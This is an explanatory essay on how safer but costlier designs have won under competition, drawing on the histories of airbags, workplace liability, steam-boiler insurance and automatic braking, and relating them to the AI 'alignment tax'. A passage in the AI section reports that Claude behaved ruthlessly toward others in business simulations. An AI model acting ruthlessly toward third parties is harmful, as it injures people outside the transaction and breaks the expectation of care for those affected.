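# When Safer but Costlier Technologies Win Under Competition: The Historical Record and What It Implies for AI Alignment

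## Why competition can keep a safer design off the market

Many products exist in a cheaper version and a safer one. A car can come with or without an airbag, and a refrigerator can run on a gas that destroys ozone or on one that does not. The safer version is usually more expensive, takes more time, or works less well, so a firm that adopts it may lose customers to a rival that does not. States that compete in arms face the same problem. Safer designs have still often won, in some markets because buyers wanted them, and in others because insurers pressed for them, governments ordered every firm to use them, or a producer found a way to profit from the change. Artificial intelligence researchers are interested in this history because they expect the methods that make AI systems safe to have similar drawbacks.

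The *safety cost* is the extra money, time or lost performance that the safer design requires compared with the cheaper one. For example, a table saw with a blade guard costs a little more, and each cut takes a little longer. *External harm* falls on people who neither make nor buy the product, like soot from a workshop chimney that settles on the neighbours' washing. A firm is *adopting alone* when it takes on the safety cost while its competitors do not, as when one taxi company sends its drivers home after eight hours while every other company in town keeps them on the road for twelve. A *common rule* is a requirement that binds all competitors in a market at once, such as a town's cap on shifts for all its taxi companies.

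A firm may turn down a safer design for any of three reasons, which people often confuse. In the first case, the firm would earn at least as much with the design as without it, but has miscalculated or does not believe the figures. In the second, the design would pay if all firms adopted it, but a firm that adopts it alone loses money. No firm moves first, even though all of them might prefer a market in which everyone had adopted it. In the third, the design would not pay the firm even if every competitor adopted it too, although it would spare society more harm than it costs.

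How firms respond to a proposed common rule is a better clue to why they refuse a safer design than the refusal itself. Makers who fear only that rivals will undercut them have reason to welcome the rule or even ask for it, while makers who would earn less under any rule have reason to fight it. The clue is imperfect, since a firm may claim a rule would ruin it to win a later deadline, and a firm that can comply cheaply may back a rule because it will hurt competitors.

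### An invented example

In this invented example, a product sells for 100 and costs 92 to make, which leaves a margin of 8. A safer version costs 5 more to make. Each unit of the cheaper version causes harm worth 12 on average, and the safer version causes none. The maker pays 2 of that 12 in settled claims, and bystanders bear the other 10.

| Circumstances | Maker's earnings per unit, cheaper version | Maker's earnings per unit, safer version | What the maker sells |
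|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 | 3 | cheaper |
| Full liability | −4 | 3 | safer |
| Buyers value the safety at 6 | 6 | up to 9 | safer |
| Common rule | illegal | 3 to 8 | safer |
| Common rule, foreign rival exempt | 6 (rival only) | 3 or less | safer at home, cheaper from the rival |

With no rule, the maker compares 8 − 2 = 6 with 8 − 5 = 3 and keeps the cheaper version, because the safer one would require spending 5 to save 2. For society as a whole, the safer version would prevent 12 of harm at a cost of 5, a net gain of 7 per unit.

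The maker's share of the harm can be this small because victims cannot prove who hurt them. Third Bit's *Regulation Works* (2026), a blog post about technology companies, describes how a long, probabilistic chain of causes makes fault hard to assign, and argues that firms can push the cost of harm onto others as long as nobody can trace the harm to them. If one victim in six can trace the injury to the product and collect, a harm of 12 costs the maker 2.

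Competition is only part of the problem. A monopolist with the same costs would also earn more from the cheaper version, because the harm falls on people who are not its customers. But if its owners cared about those people, they could accept 3 a unit instead of 6 and stay in business. A firm with rivals may not have that freedom. If a price war pushed the price down to 96, makers of the cheaper version would still earn 2 on each unit after paying their share of the harm, while the one firm making the safer version would lose 1.

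Under full liability, the courts make the maker pay for all 12. The cheaper version then loses 4 on each unit and the safer one earns 3, so the maker switches without any rule about design. Partial liability can be enough, because the maker gains from switching as soon as it bears more than 5 of the 12, about 42 per cent, provided it has the money to pay when a claim arrives.

Suppose instead that buyers know 6 of the harm falls on them. They will pay up to 106 for the safer version, which earns the maker as much as 9. Any premium over 3 makes the switch worthwhile for the maker. The switch also removes the other 4 of harm, which would have fallen on bystanders, even though no one paid for that. All this depends on buyers being able to tell the two versions apart in the shop. If they cannot, a maker of the cheaper version can claim the same safety and charge the same 106.

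A common rule works by changing the price a maker can charge. A firm that adopts the safer design alone cannot charge 105 to customers who care nothing for bystanders, because they will buy from a rival who charges 100. When every maker's costs rise by 5, prices can rise together. If the price reaches 105, each maker earns 8 a unit, 2 more than before, because it no longer pays for any harm. At 103 it earns 6, the same as before the rule. Higher prices will drive some buyers away, but at 8 a unit a maker could lose a quarter of its sales and still match its old profit. In this market, the safer design is more profitable only if every maker adopts it.

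Makers could agree among themselves to sell only the safer version, without government action, but they would need some way to inspect each other's products and punish cheats. If they all promise to sell the safer version and the price settles at 105, a maker who secretly goes back to the cheaper version and charges 104 earns 10 a unit after its share of the harm. Those who keep the promise earn 8 a unit and lose their customers to the cheat.

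If buyers have a close substitute for the whole product, the makers may also have to hold the price at 100 even when the rule binds all of them, and each then earns 3 instead of 6. In that case the safer design is never the more profitable choice for the firm. Society still gains 7 a unit, but the makers have a commercial reason to lobby against the rule.

The comparison fits into a few symbols. Let *c* be the safety cost, *h* the part of the harm that the maker bears, and *H* the whole harm. Let *v* be the extra price that buyers will pay one firm for the safer version, and *r* the rise in price when all firms adopt it. Leaving lost sales aside:

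- adopting alone pays the firm if *v* + *h* > *c*;
- adopting together pays the firms if *r* + *h* > *c*;
- society gains if *H* > *c*.

Liability raises *h*, informed buyers raise *v*, and a common rule lets *r* offset the cost that *v* could not. Cheaper engineering lowers *c*, which helps in every case. If *c* is larger than *H*, the safer design costs more than the harm it prevents, and a firm does nothing wrong by declining it.

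The outcome changes if a foreign maker selling in the same shops is exempt, so that it still produces at 92 and bears only 2 of the harm. The domestic makers can no longer move to 105 together, because their customers can buy from the foreign firm instead. At a price of 100, they earn 3 while the foreign firm earns 6. A price war hurts them as it hurt the single conscientious maker, but now it threatens a whole national industry. Each sale the foreign firm wins brings back some of the harm. If it takes the entire market, the harm returns to 12 a unit and the domestic makers go out of business.

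The effect of a safety rule on foreign competition depends largely on whether it applies to sale or manufacture. If it applies to all units sold in a country, foreign firms must also comply to sell there, which protects domestic firms in their home market. This approach does not help domestic firms compete abroad if the rule also covers the units they make for countries without one. Firms that oppose a rule often cite foreign competition, but that argument is only as strong as the evidence that their customers can switch to foreign suppliers.

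### Why people who work on AI ask the question

Developers of AI systems may face a similar choice. An *alignment method* is a technique meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and using one may make the system slower, more expensive or less capable. The *alignment tax* is the safety cost of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the phrase first appeared in a 2019 speech by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on an online forum about AI and reasoning, also counts developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as part of the tax. If the tax is zero, a developer gives up nothing by aligning a system. At the other extreme, which the entry calls "Max Tax", alignment removes all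 of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. The entry puts the likely tax somewhere between the two. EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarises two ways Christiano sees to deal with the tax: get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them to coordinate, or reduce it through research. Persuading a single developer means asking it to adopt alone, and the historical record offers some evidence of how often such requests succeed.

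Some people in the field think that alignment already pays for itself. AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (Davidad) argued in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, that misaligned products do not sell and that economic pressure therefore favours alignment. In the symbols above, he is betting on *v*. The bet looks reasonable when misbehaviour hurts the customer, as when a model lies to its user, but weaker when it hurts other people. The same conversation covered a finding by Andon Labs, which runs AI models through business simulations, that Anthropic's model Claude behaved ruthlessly in them. A customer might be content with an agent that is ruthless towards other people.

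### Add-on devices and replacement designs

An *add-on device* is a safety feature fitted to an existing design, such as an airbag in a car. A *replacement design* is a different technology that does the same job more safely, such as a new refrigerant that replaces the old one in every new refrigerator.

An online discussion among people who work on AI safety shows why the difference matters. One researcher had proposed developing a safer kind of AI that the leading laboratories could switch to, so that they would lose less by taking warning signs seriously. The proposal is an example of differential technological development, which Michael Nielsen (2024) of the Astera Institute defines as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that enhance safety. He traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A sceptic asked whether humanity had ever purposely steered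 towards a safer technology that was significantly less competitive. Others found the question odd and answered that governments regulate for safety all the time, and that nearly every product on sale would be cheaper without those rules.

The sceptic then narrowed the question to cases in which society deliberately developed one technology in place of another that brought private benefit and public harm. The new technology also had to rest on a different design principle and compete slightly less well, but still be able to take over the job. A seat belt no longer counts under these conditions. The sceptic thought solar power was the best candidate, but said someone would have to show how much of its progress came from deliberate policy and how much would have happened anyway. It is fair to ask this of any case in which a safer technology won.

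Another participant had offered explosives as an example. Early chemists knew only one or two kinds, and armies in desperate need used unstable ones that killed some of their own soldiers. Later chemists found explosives that were both stable and effective, and people chose them because they were better in every way. The safer product did replace the dangerous one, but this doesn't show whether a safer technology can win when it has disadvantages, because by the end this one had none. The users were also among those who got hurt, so they had every reason to want the safer product.

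Replacement designs are harder to introduce than add-ons, mainly because their safety cost starts high and falls only with experience. Suppose a replacement for the invented product will eventually cost 97 to make, the same as the safer version in the example, but the first batches cost 120. At a price of 100, the first maker loses 20 on each unit. Even if buyers will pay 106, it loses 14. Full liability raises the true cost of the cheaper version to 104, which is still 16 below the cost of the replacement. Each of these pressures was enough to bring in the add-on, but neither is enough here, even though the mature replacement would cost 7 less than the cheaper version under full liability. A government, a patient investor or someone else has to cover the early losses, and a competitor who waits can copy what the first maker learned.

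Replacing an old design would also make its makers' factories obsolete and devalue the skills of its mechanics and suppliers. Engineers keep improving the old design, which makes it harder for the replacement to catch up. Regulators also find it harder to require a replacement than an add-on device. They can often point to an add-on that works and estimate its price. To require a replacement that nobody has yet built at scale, they must bet that industry will manage it by the deadline, and be prepared for firms to say that they cannot.

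In AI, a filter that screens a chatbot's answers before the user sees them is an add-on device. A system built on a different principle from today's language models would be a replacement design. The sceptic doubted that anyone could make such a system competitive enough for the laboratories to switch to it.

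## Whether buyers will pay for safety: seat belts and airbags

*Willingness to pay for safety* is the extra amount buyers will pay one firm for the safer version, which is *v* in the invented example. It differs from *willingness to use* a safety device once the product has one. A household might buy a smoke alarm and then take out the battery because the toaster sets it off, while another that would never have bought an alarm might leave the one that came with the house working.

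From 1968 a federal rule, Standard 208, required carmakers to put seat belts in new cars. American buyers paid for the belts in the price of the car, but most people did not wear them. Arnould and Grabowski (1981) reported in *Auto Safety Regulation* that under 20 per cent of occupants wore belts, and federal surveys from the early 1980s, before states began to make belt use compulsory, put the figure nearer 14 per cent. Wearing a belt takes a little effort on every trip. If buckling up takes eight seconds and a driver makes a thousand trips a year, that adds up to more than two hours a year, while the danger on any one trip is tiny. A driver who won't make that effort might still pay for an airbag, which requires none.

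### The belief that safety does not sell

Ford's 1956 sales don't show whether buyers would pay for safety, though for decades people in the car industry usually cited them as proof that safety doesn't sell. Ford's advertising that year centered on a steering wheel shaped to spare the driver's chest, stronger door latches, and an optional padded dashboard and lap belts. Chevrolet outsold Ford, but it had also done so the year before, when Ford was not promoting safety, and the two cars differed in styling and engines. To measure what buyers would pay for a safety device, a maker has to sell the same car with and without it, at a stated price. No American maker did so with airbags until the 1970s.

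### The airbag from patent to Supreme Court

John Hetrick, an American engineer, patented an inflating cushion for cars in 1953. In a modern airbag, a sensor detects the sudden slowing of a crash and triggers an inflator, which fills a fabric bag in front of the occupant within a few hundredths of a second. Hetrick had no sensor or inflator fast enough, and carmakers did not adopt his idea.

The government revived it because people weren't fastening their seat belts. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed to require *passive restraints*, which protect occupants without any action on their part. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which began work in 1970, turned the proposal into an amendment to Standard 208. The amendment required every car made after 15 August 1973 to protect its occupants in a 30 mph head-on crash, whether or not they wore belts.

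On 27 April 1971, Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, complained about the rule to President Nixon in the Oval Office. Nixon secretly recorded the meeting, and FRONTLINE's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) published excerpts. Ford told Nixon that safety, emissions and bumper rules would together add between $100 and $700 or $800 to the price of a car within four years, and that people would then stop buying cars or buy foreign ones. Iacocca warned that Japanese makers were ready to take the market. He also denied that the public wanted safety, saying that thousands of customers wrote to the company about repairs but none wrote about safety.

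Three days later Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman telephoned the Transportation Secretary, John Volpe, who supported the rule, and told him that the president wanted it suspended. Ehrlichman gave two reasons: the industry had persuaded Nixon that the idea was bad, and its leaders were "basically our friends". By September the administration had a revised rule, acceptable to all four big carmakers, that delayed the deadline to the 1977 models. Volpe then asked for an earlier deadline of 1976.

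Foreign competition was a weak argument against this rule, because the rule covered all new cars sold in the United States, including imports. A hundred dollars would also have been a larger share of the price of a cheap import than of a large American sedan. Ford's fear that people would keep their old cars was a stronger argument. According to a White House memo that FRONTLINE reproduces, General Motors (GM) and Chrysler had objections but accepted the passive-restraint rule, while Ford and American Motors "objected strenuously". The memo also gives the department's estimates that the rule would cost $100 a car at first and $150 to $200 by 1975, or $1.5 to $2 billion a year. Once nearly every car had airbags, it would save 5,500 lives and prevent 200,000 disabling injuries annually. That works out at roughly $270,000 to $360,000 for each life saved, before counting the injuries prevented.

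In 1972 a federal appeals court delayed the rule again. It upheld NHTSA's power to require equipment the industry had not yet perfected, but it found the agency's specification for the crash-test dummy too loose and sent the rule back.

Ford had meanwhile proposed a cheaper way to protect people, an ignition interlock that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. NHTSA accepted it as a stopgap. According to *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004), a master's thesis on the airbag's history, drivers hated the interlocks that appeared on 1974 models, and many disconnected the wires. By the end of 1974, Congress had barred the government from requiring the device. Price had little to do with the backlash, since owners had already paid for the interlock and the belts. They objected to being forced to wear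 the belts, and their anger made politicians wary of passive restraints of every kind.

GM began selling airbags in the same model year, as a $225 to $315 option on certain Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles. It had at one point expected to sell 300,000 or more and had tooled up for over 100,000, but sold a little over 10,000 in three years. Buyers could get the same car with or without airbags at a stated price, and the overwhelming majority chose the car without them.

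How much this reflects buyers' preferences depends on how hard GM and its dealers tried to sell airbags. Abeles cites a 1976 *Wall Street Journal* survey that found many dealers knew little about the airbag, rarely mentioned it and often talked customers out of it. Some buyers who asked for an airbag car could not find one. GM told a congressional subcommittee that it had supplied dealers with a ten-minute film, placed a full-page newspaper advertisement in the top twenty markets and in national publications, and priced the option well below cost. A GM study from the period concluded that many buyers wanted airbags.

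The below-cost price is harder to interpret than GM suggested. It should have raised sales, but GM lost money on every airbag it sold, so it had no financial reason to sell more. John DeLorean, a former GM executive, argued that the company's normal costing method would have produced a price of about $100. The sales figures show that few people sought out an airbag at $225 or more when the seller was indifferent to the sale, but not how many would have bought one if dealers had pushed airbags as they pushed air conditioning.

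Officials took the episode as a warning that the public might resist mandatory safety equipment. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints workable and affordable, but declined to require them because he expected widespread resistance. He instead proposed a demonstration of up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, ordered passive restraints starting with the 1982 models.

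The Reagan administration withdrew that order in 1981, before it took effect. By then the carmakers planned to comply mostly with automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes and cost much less than airbags. Owners could detach the belts, so NHTSA said it could no longer be confident that the order would protect more people. The economists Arnould and Grabowski found that automatic belts were clearly worth their cost, and airbags less clearly so.

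State Farm, a car insurer with an interest in fewer injuries, challenged the withdrawal together with other insurers. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. The Court held that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone, and that it had given no reason for rejecting that option. The Court wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost". The ruling obliged the agency either to justify dropping the rule or to write a new one, but did not itself require airbags.

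### The Dole rule and the airbag race

Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued the new rule on 11 July 1984. It required passive restraints in 10 per cent of each maker's cars in the 1987 model year, 25 per cent in 1988, 40 per cent in 1989 and all cars in 1990. Makers could choose automatic belts, airbags or padded interiors, and cars with anything better than automatic belts earned extra credit towards the quota. Dole declined to order airbags. She thought them less cost-effective than automatic belts, even though they might protect people better, and feared that an order would provoke a backlash against an unfamiliar device.

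She also offered the carmakers a way out, as the rule would lapse if states containing two-thirds of the population passed suitable belt-use laws before April 1989. The industry therefore campaigned for belt laws. The states never met the condition, but many passed laws, so the clause helped to get people to wear belts.

Mercedes-Benz had already begun to sell airbags again, as an $800 to $900 option on some 1984 models, and it built its advertising around them. By 1989 airbags were standard on every Mercedes sold in the United States, and the company was reportedly making money on them. Ford offered them as an $815 option on the Tempo, one of its cheapest cars. It sold 10,000 to 12,000 in the first year without advertising them, about as many as GM had sold in three years. Ford cut the effective price to around $300 for buyers who chose airbags in a package with other equipment, and by one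 report it was losing money even at $815.

Orders from large fleets gave makers early sales and evidence that airbags worked. The federal government bought more than 5,000 Tempos with airbags. The insurer Allstate had run a fleet of airbag cars in the 1970s and used the results in its advertisements, and Abeles credits another insurer, State Farm, with a successful field trial.

In 1988 Chrysler announced that it would put a driver's airbag in every car it made by 1990. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had told Nixon in 1971 that customers never wrote about safety, but he now appeared in television commercials with people who had survived crashes in Chryslers. Detroit's three big carmakers went from a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 to nearly two million in 1990. Japanese firms mostly fitted automatic seat belts at first, and only 6 per cent of their 1990 models had airbags, compared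 with a third of American ones. By the 1992 model year they had overtaken the Americans, with 54 per cent compared with 49.5 per cent.

Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, conclude that makers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers became more willing as they heard about real crashes from the press and friends. Surveys that Abeles collected support this, with fewer than one buyer in ten naming safety as a car's most important attribute in the 1980s and about a third doing so in the late 1990s. It is also hard to explain by the law why Japanese makers changed course so quickly, because their automatic belts already complied.

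But the Dole rule had already changed what these buyers could choose. After 1990 a maker could no longer sell a car with only ordinary belts, so the airbag had to compete only with the automatic belt, which drivers disliked. Buyers had to be willing to pay only the difference in cost between those two devices, whereas buyers of GM's 1974 option had to be willing to pay the airbag's full price. Some people paid for an airbag to avoid a motorised belt. Mannering and Winston's evidence fits a market in which a rule removed the cheapest choice and buyers then went beyond the legal minimum. Nobody can observe whether the airbag would have spread as quickly if cars with only ordinary belts had still been on sale.

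The rule also lowered the safety cost, which the invented example in the last section held fixed. Engineering and tooling for an airbag cost about the same whether a carmaker builds ten thousand or a million, so each unit is far cheaper at high volume. GM estimated in the late 1970s that an airbag would cost the buyer $581 if the company built 400,000 airbag cars a year and $206 if it built 3.5 million, about the number of cars it sold. Carmakers that opposed the rule tended to quote figures for small production runs.

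NHTSA used *teardowns*, in which its contractors took apart an airbag system from a production car, priced the parts and labour at a stated volume, and roughly doubled the result to cover overheads and profit. The table compares some of those results with the estimates from the years of argument, using figures that Abeles compiled.

| Estimate | Cars per year | Price to the buyer (2002 dollars) |
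|---|---|---|
| Average of carmakers' estimates, 1976–82 | various | 1,032 |
| Average of estimates by NHTSA, insurers and others, 1976–82 | various | 474 |
| Ford Tempo, driver's airbag, 1988 teardown | 25,000 | 1,233 |
| Ford Tempo, driver's airbag, 1988 teardown | 350,000 | 390 |
| Ford Taurus, airbag system, 2000 teardown | 250,000 | 389 |

The carmakers' cost estimate was about right at low volume, but the regulators' estimate was closer, and even a little high, at the volume that a rule for all carmakers would bring. A firm that adopted alone faced the low-volume cost and could not know when, or whether, it would reach the high-volume cost.

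On 18 December 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed a transport bill that required driver and front-passenger airbags in all cars made from September 1997, the 1998 model year, and in all light trucks from a year later. Abeles thinks the outcome was almost settled by the time Bush signed, because the market was already moving toward airbags. Carmakers passed most of the cost on to buyers through higher prices, spread over several years and across models, and Abeles found little or no effect on total sales.

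### Lives saved, lives lost and the Peltzman argument

NHTSA estimates that airbags had saved 12,776 people by August 2003. The agency calculates this from the deaths that did occur. If airbags prevent a fraction *e* of the deaths that would otherwise occur, and *D* people die in cars that have them, then *D*/(1 − *e*) would have died without them, and the number saved is *D* × *e*/(1 − *e*). With *e* at 12 per cent, a thousand deaths imply about 136 people saved. One way to estimate *e* is to look at head-on crashes, in which the driver and front passenger suffer much the same impact. Analysts can compare the ratio of driver to passenger deaths in cars from the years when only the driver had an airbag with the ratio in cars that had none.

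Airbags also reportedly killed 231 people between 1990 and 2003 in low-speed crashes that they would probably have survived, and 142 of them were children or infants. That is about one death for every 55 people saved. During the long fight over airbags, GM, Volvo and others had correctly warned that children and people sitting too close would be at risk. Low belt use was part of the reason. Standard 208 tested cars with unbelted dummies the size of an average man, so makers built bags that inflated hard enough to stop an unbelted adult, and these could kill a small child in the front seat. In 1997 NHTSA changed the test so that makers could use gentler bags, while the makers wrote to owners and ran advertisements telling parents to put children in the back.

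Comparing two people in the same crash measures what an airbag does once a crash has begun, but not whether drivers crash more often because they feel protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman had argued that seat belts and the other equipment the government required in the 1960s had this effect. He used a statistical model of road deaths before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and actual deaths were about as high as predicted. He thought people in safer cars drove faster or less carefully, so each crash killed fewer occupants but crashes became more frequent, and some of the danger shifted to pedestrians.

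If Peltzman was right, a safety device that buyers gladly pay for can increase harm to others. The injury researcher Leon Robertson replied that Peltzman's totals included motorcycles and other vehicles that the rules did not cover, which would hide any gain among cars. Economists later found a better test in state belt laws, which took effect at different dates. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared states before and after their laws and found that higher belt use reduced deaths, though by less than the federal government had claimed. They found no significant sign that drivers compensated by taking more risks.

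The evidence for airbags is less favorable. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed individual drivers instead of national totals. Careful drivers were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, so a simple comparison of cars with and without them would overstate the devices' benefits. After allowing for this, the study found no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the three economists infer that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips. The devices may still have had an effect too small to detect in this sample, and the study measured collisions and injuries, whereas NHTSA counts deaths. But the result is a reason to treat the figure of 12,776 as what airbags did in the crashes that occurred, not as their net effect on road safety.

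### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver has not. Carmakers spread it through the American fleet without a legal requirement. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and NHTSA persuaded 20 carmakers to promise to put it on at least 95 per cent of their vehicles. The makers reported their progress, and IIHS published the results by name. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported that by December 2020 ten makers had reached the target early, but five of the 20 had the system on less than half of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reported that all 20 had met the target for lighter vehicles by December 2023, after General Motors,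 Porsche and others sharply raised their share in the last year to make the deadline. The makers met the remaining goal, for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, in 2026.

The promise was easy to keep because its standard was low. A system qualified if it could cut a car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Many cars now do much better, which IIHS attributes partly to its own harder ratings tests. This suggests that makers value a good published score even when no law requires one.

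The federal rule of May 2024, Standard 127, goes well beyond the pledge. A car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and start braking for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* gives NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, with compliance due by September 2029 for most makers. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, citing Reuters, gives the estimated cost as $354 million a year, a little over $20 per new vehicle. The cost is low partly because nearly all new cars already have some version of the system.

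The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, nevertheless fought the rule. It petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, won small changes in November 2024, and sued in January 2025, arguing that available technology could not meet the standard. Its president, John Bozzella, says the cars would brake unpredictably and annoy their drivers, and that makers might withdraw some models. This objection is more like the complaint about the interlock than the earlier one about the airbag's price. A driver who gets false alarms every week may switch a system off or stop trusting it, even if it cost very little.

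The Trump administration had the lawsuit put on hold while it reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected" and that preliminary tests of 2025 models had found trouble at high speeds and in low light. Despite the headline, the extension is only a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days after publication. The 2029 deadline remains the law unless NHTSA makes the extension final.

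## Insurers and liability law: when accidents cost the firm money

Car buyers who paid for airbags were protecting themselves and their families. A guard on a mill machine keeps workers from losing fingers, but it doesn't protect the mill's customers, who won't pay more for cloth because of it. *Liability*, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can give the mill's owner a reason to fit the guard anyway.

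### From an injury to a safer machine

A person injured by a firm can make a claim against it. Under a *negligence* rule, the victim must show that the firm was careless. Under *strict liability*, the victim only has to show that the firm's activity caused the harm. If the claim succeeds, the firm pays, provided it has the money. A firm that plans ahead weighs the average cost of such claims against the cost of prevention, like the maker in the first section's invented example.

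Many firms buy insurance against accident claims. They pay a yearly *premium*, and the insurer pays the victims, which weakens the firm's reason to be careful. Economists call this effect *moral hazard*. Insurers can counter it by inspecting a workplace before selling a policy and refusing to cover a dangerous one. They can write *exclusions*, clauses that leave certain losses uncovered, or make the firm pay the first part of every loss. They can also use *experience rating*, which adjusts the premium to the firm's own past claims.

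A hypothetical workshop has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that causes 300,000 in harm. A safety device costs 1,000 a year and halves that chance. The table leaves out the insurer's overheads.

| Circumstances | Owner's average yearly cost without the device | With the device | Does the owner buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, pays for all harm | 3,000 | 2,500 | yes |
| Uninsured, one victim in five collects | 600 | 1,300 | no |
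| Uninsured, has only 50,000 to lose | 500 | 1,250 | no |
| Insured, same premium for every workshop | 3,000 | 4,000 | no |
| Insured, premium follows the risk | 3,000 | 2,500 | yes |

The insurer must know that the device halves the risk to offer the right discount. One workshop has an accident about once a century, so its history is too sparse to show this. Ten thousand similar workshops have about a hundred accidents a year, enough to compare those that have the device with those that don't.

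Lawyers call a firm that owns too little to pay for the harm it causes *judgment-proof*. Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the cover would benefit the people it harms. The law can fix this by requiring firms to prove they can pay before they do business, as the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 does for tanker owners up to a limit.

### American workplaces before and after 1908

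Around 1900, American employers faced little liability for workplace accidents. Judges usually ruled against injured workers who had accepted a known risk, had been partly at fault, or had been hurt through a fellow employee's mistake. Mark Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States* (2001) reports that only about half of the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything, and that the average payment was about half a year's wages. Employers had adopted labor-saving methods with little regard for safety. In 1900–04, accidents killed 3.53 workers per thousand each year in American soft-coal mines and 1.28 in British mines. Geology explains part of the difference, because thick seams near the surface let American companies mine quickly and cheaply with more blasting and less supervision.

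In 1908 Congress passed a liability law that sharply limited the defenses interstate railroads could use. Aldrich roughly estimates that the cost to a railroad of a worker's death rose from $200 to $2,000. American railroads had 2.5 worker deaths per thousand employees in 1901. At that rate, a company with 10,000 employees would expect 25 deaths a year, and their yearly cost would rise from $5,000 to $50,000.

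The states went further with *workers' compensation*, which pays injured workers at a fixed rate regardless of fault. New York passed the first such law in 1910, and 44 states passed one between 1911 and 1921. Many employers welcomed the laws because they made costs predictable and reduced labor disputes. Large firms began to guard their machines, hire safety engineers and require hard hats. In the steel industry, injuries fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 11.7 in 1937–39, and the death rate fell by two-thirds.

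Liability doesn't explain all of this. Workers changed jobs less often, so fewer were inexperienced, and electric power replaced dangerous belts and shafts. Comparing large and small firms is more informative, because both went through these changes under the same laws. Small firms paid much the same premium whatever their accident record, and Aldrich finds that the compensation laws had little effect on them. This matches the table's prediction for a flat premium, although small firms were also less able to afford safety engineers.

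### Steam boilers

In the 1850s, American steam boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Most people considered the explosions acts of God, but members of the Polytechnic Club, a discussion group, disagreed, and some of them helped found the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866. Engineers in Manchester had already set up an association to inspect boilers, and another English company had added insurance in 1859. The insurance gave owners a reason to accept inspection and the company a reason to inspect carefully, because it would have to pay if its inspector missed a crack.

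A. D. Risteen, who worked for Hartford, described the boiler insurance business in a chapter of *Yale Readings in Insurance* (ed. Zartman, 1909). The usual premium for three years was 1 per cent of the sum insured, so $5,000 of cover on a boiler cost about $17 a year. Only about a tenth of premium income went on losses, and another tenth was profit. The rest paid for selling policies and inspecting boilers.

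Hartford refused to insure boilers it thought unsafe, and its price did not depend on a boiler's condition. Before it issued a policy, an inspector crawled inside the boiler where possible, measured its plates and answered up to 75 questions. If he found a serious defect, the owner had to repair it before the company would proceed. Inspectors then returned about four times a year, usually announcing only one of the visits. On one surprise visit to a Massachusetts cotton mill, an inspector found the boiler room empty and heard steam escaping. He pulled the fire out from under a boiler whose end was bulging and close to giving way.

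Hartford could not force an owner to make repairs, but it could cancel the policy. If the boiler then exploded, the owner had no insurance. Liability law strengthened the threat of cancellation because victims who sued could use the inspector's warning as evidence of negligence.

In 1908 the company carried out 124,990 full inspections, found 15,878 dangerous defects and condemned 572 boilers. Risteen says most owners of condemned boilers had not known of the danger. The inspections prevented fewer explosions than the number of defects, since some of these boilers would have held and some owners would have found the trouble themselves. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written around the company's fiftieth anniversary, reported that inspection reduced losses and warned that cutting inspection could raise losses by much more than it saved.

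Railroads mostly did not insure their locomotive boilers, and explosions of these boilers caused very heavy losses. Fitch saw signs that the losses declined after the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, began requiring its approval for boiler design and inspection. Government inspection seems to have helped where insurers were absent.

### Sprinklers in the New England mills

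A *mutual* insurer belongs to its policyholders, who cover one another's losses. Zachariah Allen founded the first of the New England factory mutuals in Providence in 1835. For decades the mutuals inspected mills about once a year, and not very systematically. Edward Atkinson, president of the Boston Manufacturers' Mutual, writes in Zartman's textbook that from 1878 his company cancelled policies on mills that the owners could not bring up to standard, inspected mills quarterly and sorted its past fires by cause.

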